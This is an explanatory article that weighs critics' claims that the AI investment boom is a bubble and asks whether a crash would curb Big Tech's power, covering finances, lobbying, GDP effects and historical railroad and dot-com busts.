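# Would a burst AI bubble curb Big Tech's power? The industry critics' argument

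## Who are the critics, and why do they call the AI boom a bubble?

AI is in a bubble if investment and share prices exceed what the resulting profits can justify. Critics of the technology industry have warned of one since 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and set off a wave of spending on data centres and chips. Some people hope that a crash, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in AI share prices and investment, would bring political change. They think it would weaken Big Tech, the largest established technology companies (chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), and strengthen the case for antitrust action and for regulation in the public interest.

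The hope that a burst AI bubble would curb Big Tech's power combines three questions that can have different answers: whether investors have overpriced AI, whether a crash would reduce the largest companies' power, and whether legislators would then write new rules. Most of the public argument has been about money, and the people who make it most forcefully have rather different reasons.

### The critics

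Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He co-founded an AI company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. He began warning about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, in 2019 and about their economics in 2023, according to *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

Ed Zitron came to the subject from public relations. He runs a small PR firm, hosts the weekly podcast *Better Offline* and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, which has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile excerpted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026).

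The AI Now Institute is a policy research institute led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. In June 2025, Kak, Myers West and their colleague Kate Brennan published *Artificial Power*, a long report on how AI concentrates power in a few companies and how the public might resist. They write flatly that "this is a bubble", but finance is a side matter for them. They use the bubble as evidence that the industry's power is less secure than it seems.

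The critics also read each other's work. Brennan, Kak and Myers West cite Zitron's newsletter as a source on Anthropic's losses, and Zitron credits Marcus as an early voice on the limits of the models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Their arguments

Marcus argues that AI developers (companies whose main business is building models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) all train similar models on similar data with similar methods. Because they can easily copy each other's advances, none can keep a lead for long. Customers move to the cheapest model, so developers cut prices even where demand is strong, while the bills for training and running the models stay high. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports Marcus's comparison with airlines, which also face intense competition, depend on expensive machines from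 outside suppliers and earn small margins. Marcus adds that the models still make errors that heavy spending has failed to remove, and these errors limit demand.

Zitron's argument starts with OpenAI's finances. In documents discussed in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), he found that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference, the running of models for users, between January 2024 and September 2025. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so he used those payments to calculate its minimum revenue. He concluded that OpenAI spent two or three times its revenue on inference alone, before paying for training, staff or buildings.

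In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, published in September 2024, Zitron argued that AI developers were using investors' money to sell below cost, and that start-ups had built products on those artificially low prices. When the money runs short, he argued, the developers will have to charge what the service costs, and the increase will pass down to everyone who depends on them.

Marcus expects competition to push prices down, while Zitron expects costs to push them up. The two forecasts are more compatible than they seem, because a developer that is losing money at current prices would lose customers to a cheaper rival if it raised them.

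AI Now's case concerns who gains from size. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centres on the largest scale, own the computing power that every large model needs. A belief that bigger models are better models suits them, because it turns other companies into their tenants. Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue that this interest drove the build-out without any clear route to profit, and they write that profit-making uses do not exist "or are even on the horizon". (They also think Big Tech has protected itself against the losses, which bears on power more than on price.)

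### The arithmetic of a bubble

In November 2025, the economist Ryan Cummings, of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, made a simple financial case for calling the AI boom a bubble by comparing what four companies had spent with their revenue from AI products. *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025) reports his figures. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had spent $335 billion in a year on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips, and research and development brought the total to around $400 billion. Cummings found that their AI products brought in $15 to 20 billion. He left out OpenAI, which was on track for another $20 billion.

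A gap of that size does not prove a bubble, since a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it. But the later that money arrives, the less it is worth to investors now, because a dollar today can earn interest in the meantime. At 5% a year, a payment of $100,000 due in ten years is worth about $61,000 now, and the same payment due in fifty years is worth about $8,700. Cummings pointed out that railways, factory electrification and the internet all took a long time to spread through the economy. If AI does too, its profits may be large and still arrive too late to justify what investors have paid. The wait is more expensive with AI chips, because new versions reduce the value of old ones. Marcus makes this point against those who expect surplus data centres to stay useful, as surplus railway track did.

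Cummings dismissed the common defense that the largest companies pay for the boom out of their own earnings. A company that spends $400 billion and gets back $50 billion has lost its shareholders $350 billion, whether the money came from profits or from a bank. The source of the money affects whether the company goes bankrupt, but that is a different question from whether its shares are overpriced.

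Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, makes revenue harder to interpret. Suppose a chipmaker puts $10 billion into a developer, which buys $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion in sales, though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Investors who treat those sales as evidence of demand bid up the chipmaker's shares, which makes the next such deal easier to fund. Myers West's example was Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which had agreed to pay OpenAI for each gigawatt of capacity it brought online, while OpenAI bought Nvidia chips to build that capacity. Zuckerman, in *Govern or Be Governed*, reports that Marcus called such payments a form of subsidy. The arrangement does no damage if the developer later finds enough paying users, but until then the supplier's sales are poor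 evidence that those users exist.

None of this requires AI to be useless. Cummings uses it for his own coding and accepts that it raises productivity. In the same discussion the journalist Brian Merchant described the work of Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who compared 58 past technology booms and picked out four warning signs:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money
- "pure plays", companies whose fate depends on it entirely
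- inexperienced investors
- a shared story that draws everyone in at once

Merchant found all four in AI. He compared it most closely to radio and aviation in the 1920s, both of which changed the world after ruining many of their early shareholders. This is the strongest version of the bubble argument because it can hold even if AI models improve. Marcus and Zitron base their versions more on the technology's failings.

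### The numbers in late 2026

Revenue has grown much faster than the critics expected. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus guessed in August 2025 that the whole sector was taking in about $25 billion a year. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualised revenue scales a short recent period up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the money received so far. But the money received has also grown quickly. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025.

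Spending has grown too. Ma put the hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure for 2026 at more than $700 billion, roughly double Cummings's figure. Adding OpenAI back into Cummings's comparison gives about ten dollars of spending for each dollar of AI revenue in late 2025. Comparing $700 billion with Todd's $100 billion gives roughly seven to one, though that leaves out the hyperscalers' other AI sales. So the ratio has improved, but the dollar shortfall has widened from about $360 billion to about $600 billion.

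Profits are still rare among AI developers. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though Stan notes that much of this came from a one-off charge. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, concedes that Anthropic had one profitable quarter but attributes it to heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. By contrast, Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported on 17 November that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. But Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital expenditure, so its results show that the spending continues, but not whether the buyers will earn it back.

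Zitron's recent writing focuses on that dependence. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft earned about $34 billion in AI revenue in its 2026 financial year, $24.1 billion of it from OpenAI. Microsoft's capital expenditure that year was about $115 billion. Zitron also adds up $4.6 trillion of future obligations across the industry. About $3 trillion of this is commitments that the largest companies keep off their balance sheets, such as leases that have not started and contracts they must pay whether or not they use the service. The rest is what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend, much of it with those same companies. One data centre can therefore be counted twice, once as the hyperscaler's lease and again as the developer's contract to use it, so the total overstates what anyone could lose. Zitron's underlying worry still holds, because a large part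 of the hyperscalers' expected AI income depends on two customers that have yet to show lasting profits.

He is less convincing when he denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating dramatically. Anthropic took in three and a half times as much in six months as in the whole previous year.

The models have improved as well. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on its expert questions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

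### The forecasting record

The critics have published enough dated or checkable claims for readers to judge their record. Zitron made several of them in August 2024, when *Burst Damage* suggested that a week of falling technology shares might be the start of the collapse.

| Claim | Made | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no developer will keep a technical lead, and price wars will follow | August 2023 | Held |
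| Marcus: profits will be hard to find | August 2023 | Held so far for developers |
| Zitron: AI has three quarters to prove itself | March 2024 | Failed |
| Zitron: OpenAI has "maybe six months" | August 2024 | Failed |
| Zitron: OpenAI will not be able to go public | August 2024 | Open; OpenAI plans to list in 2027 |
| Zitron: language models have "effectively plateaued" | September 2024 | Failed |
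| AI Now: no profit-making uses on the horizon | June 2025 | Too strong on demand, open on profit |
| Marcus: "We are off the cliff" | August 2025 | Premature by more than a year at least |
| Zitron: Big Tech needs $2 trillion of extra AI revenue by 2030 | November 2025 | Open |
| Marcus: the bubble seems to have popped | November 2026 | Open |

Marcus was most accurate about competition. *AI空头”思考*, by 龙, summarises for Chinese readers a September 2026 podcast in which he said that no developer now stays ahead for more than two weeks and that prices had fallen by a factor of a thousand or more within two or three years. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, found the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models roughly level. He was right about the price war, but it did not keep the business small as he expected, because usage grew faster than prices fell. He has also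 changed his argument about the technology. He now says that scaling alone stopped producing gains around 2024 and that recent gains come from code interpreters and other software wrapped around the models, an approach he traces to the older, rule-based tradition in AI. That may be so, but customers paying for the results have little reason to care which part of the system produced them.

Zitron's misses are harder to excuse as bad timing. Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complains that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point about valuation, since a share can stay overpriced for years. But his 2024 deadlines assumed that investors would refuse to provide the next round of money. He thought it "a little tough to imagine" how the boom could continue even if OpenAI raised another $10 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion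 in one share sale, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) lists as the largest ever.

That sale came during a fall in AI shares that Marcus took for the end of the boom. On 13 November he counted six-month losses of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that rents out AI computing power and often borrows heavily to buy chips). He also conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Three days later, he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped, and he doubted that Anthropic could easily sell shares in such a market. Anthropic sold them on 19 November, and they closed 17% above the offer price on a day when the main US indexes hit seven-month lows. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports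 a market value well below the $2 trillion that Marcus says the company wanted. That value is still about forty times Anthropic's annualised first-half revenue, which makes sense only if growth continues and eventually turns into profit.

Part of the sell-off had little to do with AI's earnings. *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life. Nvidia's shares opened 12 to 14% lower but had recovered most of the loss by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Marcus still sees a link to AI's finances, because Nvidia under Huang had funded many of its own customers and his successor may stop.

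In 2024, Zitron set a stricter test than share prices. He would call the bubble popped when the major cloud companies publicly and significantly cut their spending on generative AI, or when OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed or sold itself on poor terms. Neither had happened by 1 December 2026. The investor Jim Chanos, who makes money when share prices fall, said in the September podcast with Marcus that, by his calculation, the hyperscalers' return on each new dollar invested peaked in 2024 and, on its present path, will drop below their cost of capital by the middle of 2027.

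## How would a crash weaken the industry's hold on government?

If Chanos is right about the hyperscalers' returns, investors may stop paying for the boom. The hope that this would loosen the industry's hold on government rests on four claims about how that hold works:

- High valuations help pay for lobbying, campaigns and acquisitions, so a crash would leave less to spend.
- Forecasts of human-level AI and of a race with China persuade officials to hold back, so a crash would discredit them.
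- Governments hesitate to regulate an industry that drives growth, so a crash would end the hesitation.
- The public would blame technology executives for the damage, and politicians would have to respond.

This argument is reconstructed from several people's claims, and neither Marcus nor Zitron nor AI Now's researchers make all of it.

### What the critics have said about a crash

In his 2024 essay on a "subprime AI crisis", Zitron feared a collapse that "could be ruinous to big tech", hurt start-ups and further weaken public support for the industry. He expected tens of thousands of people to lose their jobs, but this warning included no forecast of regulation. He also thought that Amazon and Google could cut their AI spending and still have "their own profitable monopolies to point to".

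Marcus wants regulation whatever the market does. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that AI companies leave society to bear the harm their products do, much as factories once dumped chemicals in the water. His examples included deepfakes, defamation and biased screening of job applicants. Those harms don't depend on share prices, so his case for rules does not depend on a crash. His call for consumers to boycott generative AI doesn't depend on one either.

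AI Now comes closest to the full argument. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". But the hopeful signs they cite are a turn in public opinion and the government's antitrust wins against Google, and they add that the industry has never had more resources. In November 2025, Hendrix asked Myers West whether a burst bubble would create an opening for new protections. She answered that reformers were "not well-placed" to make the moves that mattered, but she thought they could lay the groundwork and should plan for a crash.

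### Money

Marcus told Hendrix in 2024 that promises had become a "free currency that drives stock valuations", and that overselling the technology was giving a few people money and power. If high valuations bring power, a crash should reduce it, though how much depends on who funds the industry's political activity.

After a crash, people whose wealth is largely in AI company shares would have less to give to political groups. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms, a large sum by the standards of American elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which hide their donors. Most of the public fight was between Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and a national rulebook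 that overrides state laws, and Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

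Lobbying has grown too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on it in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. But the established companies show a different pattern. The Norwegian technology site behind digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises figures that the Financial Times took from public filings:

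| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | roughly level |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | roughly level |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

A crash that ruined both AI developers would remove the part of lobbying spending that has grown but leave two-thirds of the total in place. Google and Microsoft can pay for lobbying from search, advertising and cloud profits, as they did before the boom. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the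 first quarter.

The same companies also spend money on state elections. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests had put tens of millions of dollars into California races that could decide the state's rules on AI and data centres.

Lobbying is also very cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on it in a quarter, about 0.01% of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, so Nvidia could lose most of its income and still afford its lobbyists.

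It is also unclear how much influence the election money bought. Stan counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, and reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks had spent heavily in the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he is right, a crash that cut off this money would do little to reduce the industry's influence.

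But election results may understate the money's influence. Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured stricter rules. A legislator who has watched that happen may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar. Leading the Future tried something similar against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, spending more than $8.1 million to defeat him in a congressional primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's role further complicates the argument, because a crash that hurt Anthropic and its staff would also reduce funding for the side that wants more regulation.

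Acquisitions depend on share prices more directly. A company worth $1 trillion can buy a $10 billion start-up by giving the sellers 1% of its shares. If its value halves, the same purchase takes 2%. But a crash would probably make the start-up cheaper too, and a buyer with enough cash does not have to pay in shares.

### The promise

In *AI's False Gods* (2025), the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West document the use of grand forecasts in lobbying. They call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task, "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal that large seems to justify almost any expense or harm, and nobody has defined it well enough to test. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate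 by saying that people were not set up to solve climate change anyway, which leaves AGI as the best hope.

The race with China adds urgency, since any rule that slows an American company can seem to help a Chinese one. According to the chapter, opponents used this argument against three proposals in Congress: a federal data-protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms, and a broad bill on AI accountability. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump at the start of his second term that America "must win the AI war". Andreessen had invoked Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation.

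In his August 2023 essay *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, Marcus argued that governments were basing policy on the premise that generative AI would change the world, and that pressure to develop it quickly was slowing rules on privacy, bias, transparency and misinformation. If the premise proved false, he wrote, consumers would have gone without protection, and the United States would have raised tensions with China, "over a mirage". It follows that a government that stopped believing the premise would have one less reason to delay those rules, though Marcus did not say that a crash would change its mind.

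Whether a crash would weaken the industry's hold on government depends on why investors lost faith. They might decide that AI does not work, or only that profits will arrive too late or go to somebody else. Only the first conclusion would discredit the forecasts, and the models' progress makes that conclusion harder to believe. In 2025 Brennan, Kak and Myers West dismissed FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, as too narrow to be much evidence about AGI. By September 2026, according to Todd, models had scored 94% on it. The test may be narrow, but officials who see such results are unlikely to conclude from a fall in share prices that AI does not work.

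The argument about competition with China depends even less on profit. A government that regards AI as a weapon will want it whether or not it is profitable, and a crash at home could worsen the fear of falling behind. AI Now's own account of the history includes a precedent. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put $1 billion into a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because of anxiety about Japan. The programme failed to meet its own goals, but a generation later people in Washington were making the same kind of argument about China.

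Politicians may also try to sustain belief in AI's promise after a crash. Cummings, the Stanford economist, told Hendrix that he expected the Trump administration to "double down" if AI shares fell and to revive the hype, because its priority would be to get share prices to recover. His prediction covers only one administration, but the critics' argument requires the opposite response.

A crash could also hurt reformers who want safety rules, because many of them ask for regulation on the grounds that AI will become very powerful. AI Now's researchers dislike the alliance with these reformers and argue that warnings of catastrophe serve as advertising for the product. If a crash persuaded people that AI was a dud, it would weaken both the industry's case for special treatment and the safety movement's case for strict limits. The case for privacy, competition and consumer protection would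 survive better because it rests on harms people can already see.

### Dependence

Governments may also hold back from regulating the industry because they think the economy needs it. In 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety documentation and reviews for the largest AI models, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed the bill. AI Now's chapter argues that AI companies want to be "too big to fail", and notes that seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

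*The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has told agencies to weaken environmental and permitting rules for data centres and has tried to block state and local regulation of AI. Chen sees this federal support as the beginnings of an industrial policy. *Research & Policy Primers*, a guide from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), quotes his finding that government capacity now sustains AI investments that "prop up core economic sectors".

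The most striking evidence of dependence came from Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. In September 2025 he calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year. People often repeat this as a claim that AI made up over 90% of growth, but Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

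Both figures can be right because they measure different things. GDP is the value of what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on equipment from abroad. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by $30. The 92% figure compares the whole $100 with GDP growth because it counts investment without subtracting imports. Furman's later estimate accounts for imports, which make up most of the spending.

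The earlier 92% figure is also a share of slow growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in the first half of 2025, or roughly 0.8% over the six months, so 92% of that growth was a little over 0.7% of GDP. The category also covers more than AI, including ordinary office computers and every kind of business software. Furman cautioned at the time that the economy would still have grown without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

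So the country's output depends on AI investment much less than the famous figure suggests. The country depends on AI more heavily through share prices. Cummings told Hendrix that the seven largest technology companies had supplied half of the S&P 500's growth since ChatGPT appeared. He thought a lasting fall of 20 to 40% in share prices would probably cause a recession, because households would cut their spending as their retirement savings shrank. He expected the damage to be similar to that of the dot-com crash, perhaps a little worse, but much less than in 2008, when falling house prices also crippled the banks.

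This makes the effect of a crash on regulation hard to predict. Officials who held back to protect the boom would no longer have that reason. But in a recession they would want investment from any source, and a company that offered to start building again could ask for a lot in return. The claim is strongest if the crash stays within the AI sector and the rest of the economy carries on, so that governments learn they can manage without the sector. Furman's 0.3% figure makes that outcome somewhat more plausible, provided the damage to household wealth is limited.

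### Blame

Merchant, a journalist in residence at AI Now and so from the same circle as Myers West, made the argument about public anger in the same discussion with Hendrix. He said he had never seen people so angry at technology's leaders in more than 15 years of covering the field. Executives, he said, had announced that their products would replace half of all jobs while becoming immensely rich themselves. People resented the banks that got bailouts after the 2008 crisis, but Merchant expected "a lot more anger" if the technology industry led the next downturn. He advised labour organisers to prepare to push back "when and if this bubble bursts and leaves these firms more vulnerable".

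He was describing an opportunity, and he said himself that he was no financial expert. He did not predict that Congress would pass anything.

A year later, on 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The hyperscalers were still spending at record levels, so the anger arose without a crash.

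A crash might remove some of the public's grievances against the industry. POGO lists fears about mass unemployment, electricity prices and water use, which are largely complaints that the industry is building too much or succeeding too well. If construction stopped, people near the proposed sites would have less to oppose. New grievances over lost savings and jobs would replace the old ones and could be stronger, but voters in a recession often blame the government in power, and executives could encourage them to.

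A recession usually weakens unions' bargaining position too, because it makes workers more afraid of losing their jobs and gives employers more applicants to choose from. The opening Merchant describes therefore depends on the companies losing more strength than their workers do. That is more likely at an AI developer that has run out of investors than at Google or Microsoft, which could cut jobs and still make large profits.

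## Would the largest companies lose power or gain it?

The critics themselves give one of the best reasons to doubt that a crash would weaken Big Tech. In the second chapter of *Artificial Power*, researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that the largest companies can afford to gamble on AI because "the house always wins". They expect other people to pay for much of the damage when the bubble bursts.

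### How Big Tech limits its losses

AI developers rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which collect fees whichever model turns out best. This protects a cloud company if it backs the wrong developer, but protects it less if customers stop paying for AI altogether, because the fees would fall too. Microsoft is exposed to that risk, since OpenAI supplies about 70% of its AI revenue.

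Big Tech also controls the software and devices through which most people use AI. Microsoft dominates business software, Google dominates search, Apple dominates mobile devices, and Meta sells advertising across Facebook and Instagram. If models become cheap and interchangeable, as Marcus expects, a company that already has the users can add one to its products.

AI Now's researchers illustrate this with the events of 27 January 2025. Investors had learned that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had built a model comparable to OpenAI's latest with a fraction of the computing power. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% that day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the list of gainers does not include Microsoft or Alphabet. Investors were also reacting to cheaper AI, whereas a crash in which customers lost interest in AI could hurt all of these companies.

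The researchers describe three ways of limiting the cost of unwanted data centres:

- **Reuse.** A company can move ordinary cloud services and storage into a surplus building. This is harder with the newest sites, which house dense clusters of AI chips that produce far more heat.
- **Leases.** Big Tech rents some of its data centres and can decline to renew, as Microsoft did with some leases in early 2025.
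- **Electricity bills.** A utility may build a power station for a data centre and expect to recover the cost over decades. But contracts with such customers commit them for only about two years on average. If the data centre closes, the utility still has to pay for the power station, and other customers' bills may rise to cover it.

Leases are now less of a way out than they were when AI Now published the chapter, given the binding commitments Zitron counted in 2026.

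### Who would fail first

Companies that fund what they build from their own earnings could see their share prices collapse without going bankrupt, as Cummings told Hendrix. Google could lose half its market value and still pay its staff from advertising revenue.

CoreWeave has no such cushion. It lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest expense was $846 million, about 23% of revenue. For the full year, CoreWeave expects revenue of about $13 billion and plans capital expenditure of $37 to 39 billion. Even if it had no running costs, it would need roughly $25 billion beyond its revenue to pay for that investment.

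Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculates in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, and reports that the company expects $9 billion in prepayments. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now. It has $132.5 billion of orders, but these will bring in money only if its customers can pay.

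Oracle sits between the neoclouds and the hyperscalers. It has an older software business, but Myers West told Hendrix that it lacked the cash to honour its huge contract with OpenAI and would have to borrow. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders.

Developers that depend on new investment and neoclouds that depend on new loans would therefore probably fail first, followed by Oracle and then the hyperscalers. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at an anti-monopoly group, expects the neoclouds and Oracle to be among the first to struggle and the cloud giants to try to buy them. The giants might find this easier than today, because any capital spending they cancelled would leave more cash for acquisitions.

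### What earlier busts did to ownership

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gives the same warning in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), which argues that a railroad-style bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The market is already concentrated. In December 2025, Wheeler said that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Blakeley (2026), a critic of the industry, reaches a similar conclusion in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*.

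The railroads partly support the warning. The American rail network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). In September 1873 New York's largest banks stopped lending to Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, who had been using his depositors' money to build a railroad. His bank closed, and within two years a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

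A bust can ruin an industry's leaders and still leave the industry in fewer hands. Cooke was as well connected as anyone in the railroad industry, but he lost his bank. Some thirty years and two more busts later, in the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage. The winners included financiers such as J.P. Morgan, who reorganised bankrupt lines.

The dot-com crash had a more mixed result. Ownership of telecoms networks became more concentrated as surviving carriers bought bankrupt ones. But the leading technology companies changed. Scherer lists the eight most valuable US technology companies at the peak of the bubble as Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, IBM, Oracle, Qualcomm, AT&T and Verizon. Only Microsoft was still in the top eight in March 2026. Most of that change came long after the crash, so the crash alone cannot explain it. The change still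 shows that big companies can lose their position.

Newcomers had an advantage then that they may lack after an AI crash, because telecoms companies had laid fibre-optic cable that stayed useful for decades. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that railroads, power stations and fibre all outlasted the investors who lost money on them, and that the companies that took them over could not keep most of the benefit. A railroad charged an Iowa farmer for the weight and distance of his grain. It could not see how profitable his farm was, and it could not easily go into farming. So when access to distant markets made the farm more productive, the farmer kept much of the gain.

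Kshirsagar thinks AI differs in each respect. Cloud companies face no limit on the rates they charge, can see which customers' applications are succeeding, and already sell competing software. He also estimates that an AI chip is useful for one to three years. A start-up that bought two-year-old chips from a bankrupt neocloud would have to compete with companies running newer ones.

His argument about prices assumes that cloud companies could charge more as AI became more valuable to their customers. The price war between AI developers makes that less certain, and Kshirsagar accepts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could spread the benefits more widely. The chips may also last longer than he thinks. Scherer has suggested they could be productive for two to three years, or perhaps as many as five or six. The buildings and power connections will outlast the chips.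 Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds acquire assets cheaply, which would at least change who owns them.

### How Big Tech could lose

The largest companies are less safe than they were when AI Now published its chapter, because they have started to borrow. Ahamed writes that competition has pushed even the hyperscalers to supplement their own money with debt. Scherer counts $125 billion of new debt tied to AI infrastructure in the first ten months of 2025, more than seven times as much as in the same period of 2024. Meta has placed $30 billion of borrowing for one data centre in a separate company to keep it off its own balance sheet.

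Company accounts may also understate the cost. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips and records a cost of $10 billion a year because it assumes they will last six years. If they last only three, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and the company has overstated its annual profit by $10 billion. At the end of the third year, it still lists the chips as worth $30 billion and has to write that off at once.

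Scherer cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate that such assumptions will hide $176 billion of costs across the hyperscalers over three years. Burry thinks the assumptions inflate Microsoft's profit by 13%, Meta's by 24% and Oracle's by 48%. Correcting the accounts would lower share prices but take no cash from the companies, which have already paid for the chips.

A crash would also make new borrowing more expensive. At 5% interest, $100 billion of debt costs $5 billion a year, and at 8% it costs $8 billion. Microsoft could afford the difference, while a similar rise in rates could ruin a neocloud. This weakens the case that a crash would curb Big Tech, because the same shock can make a large company poorer and leave it with fewer competitors.

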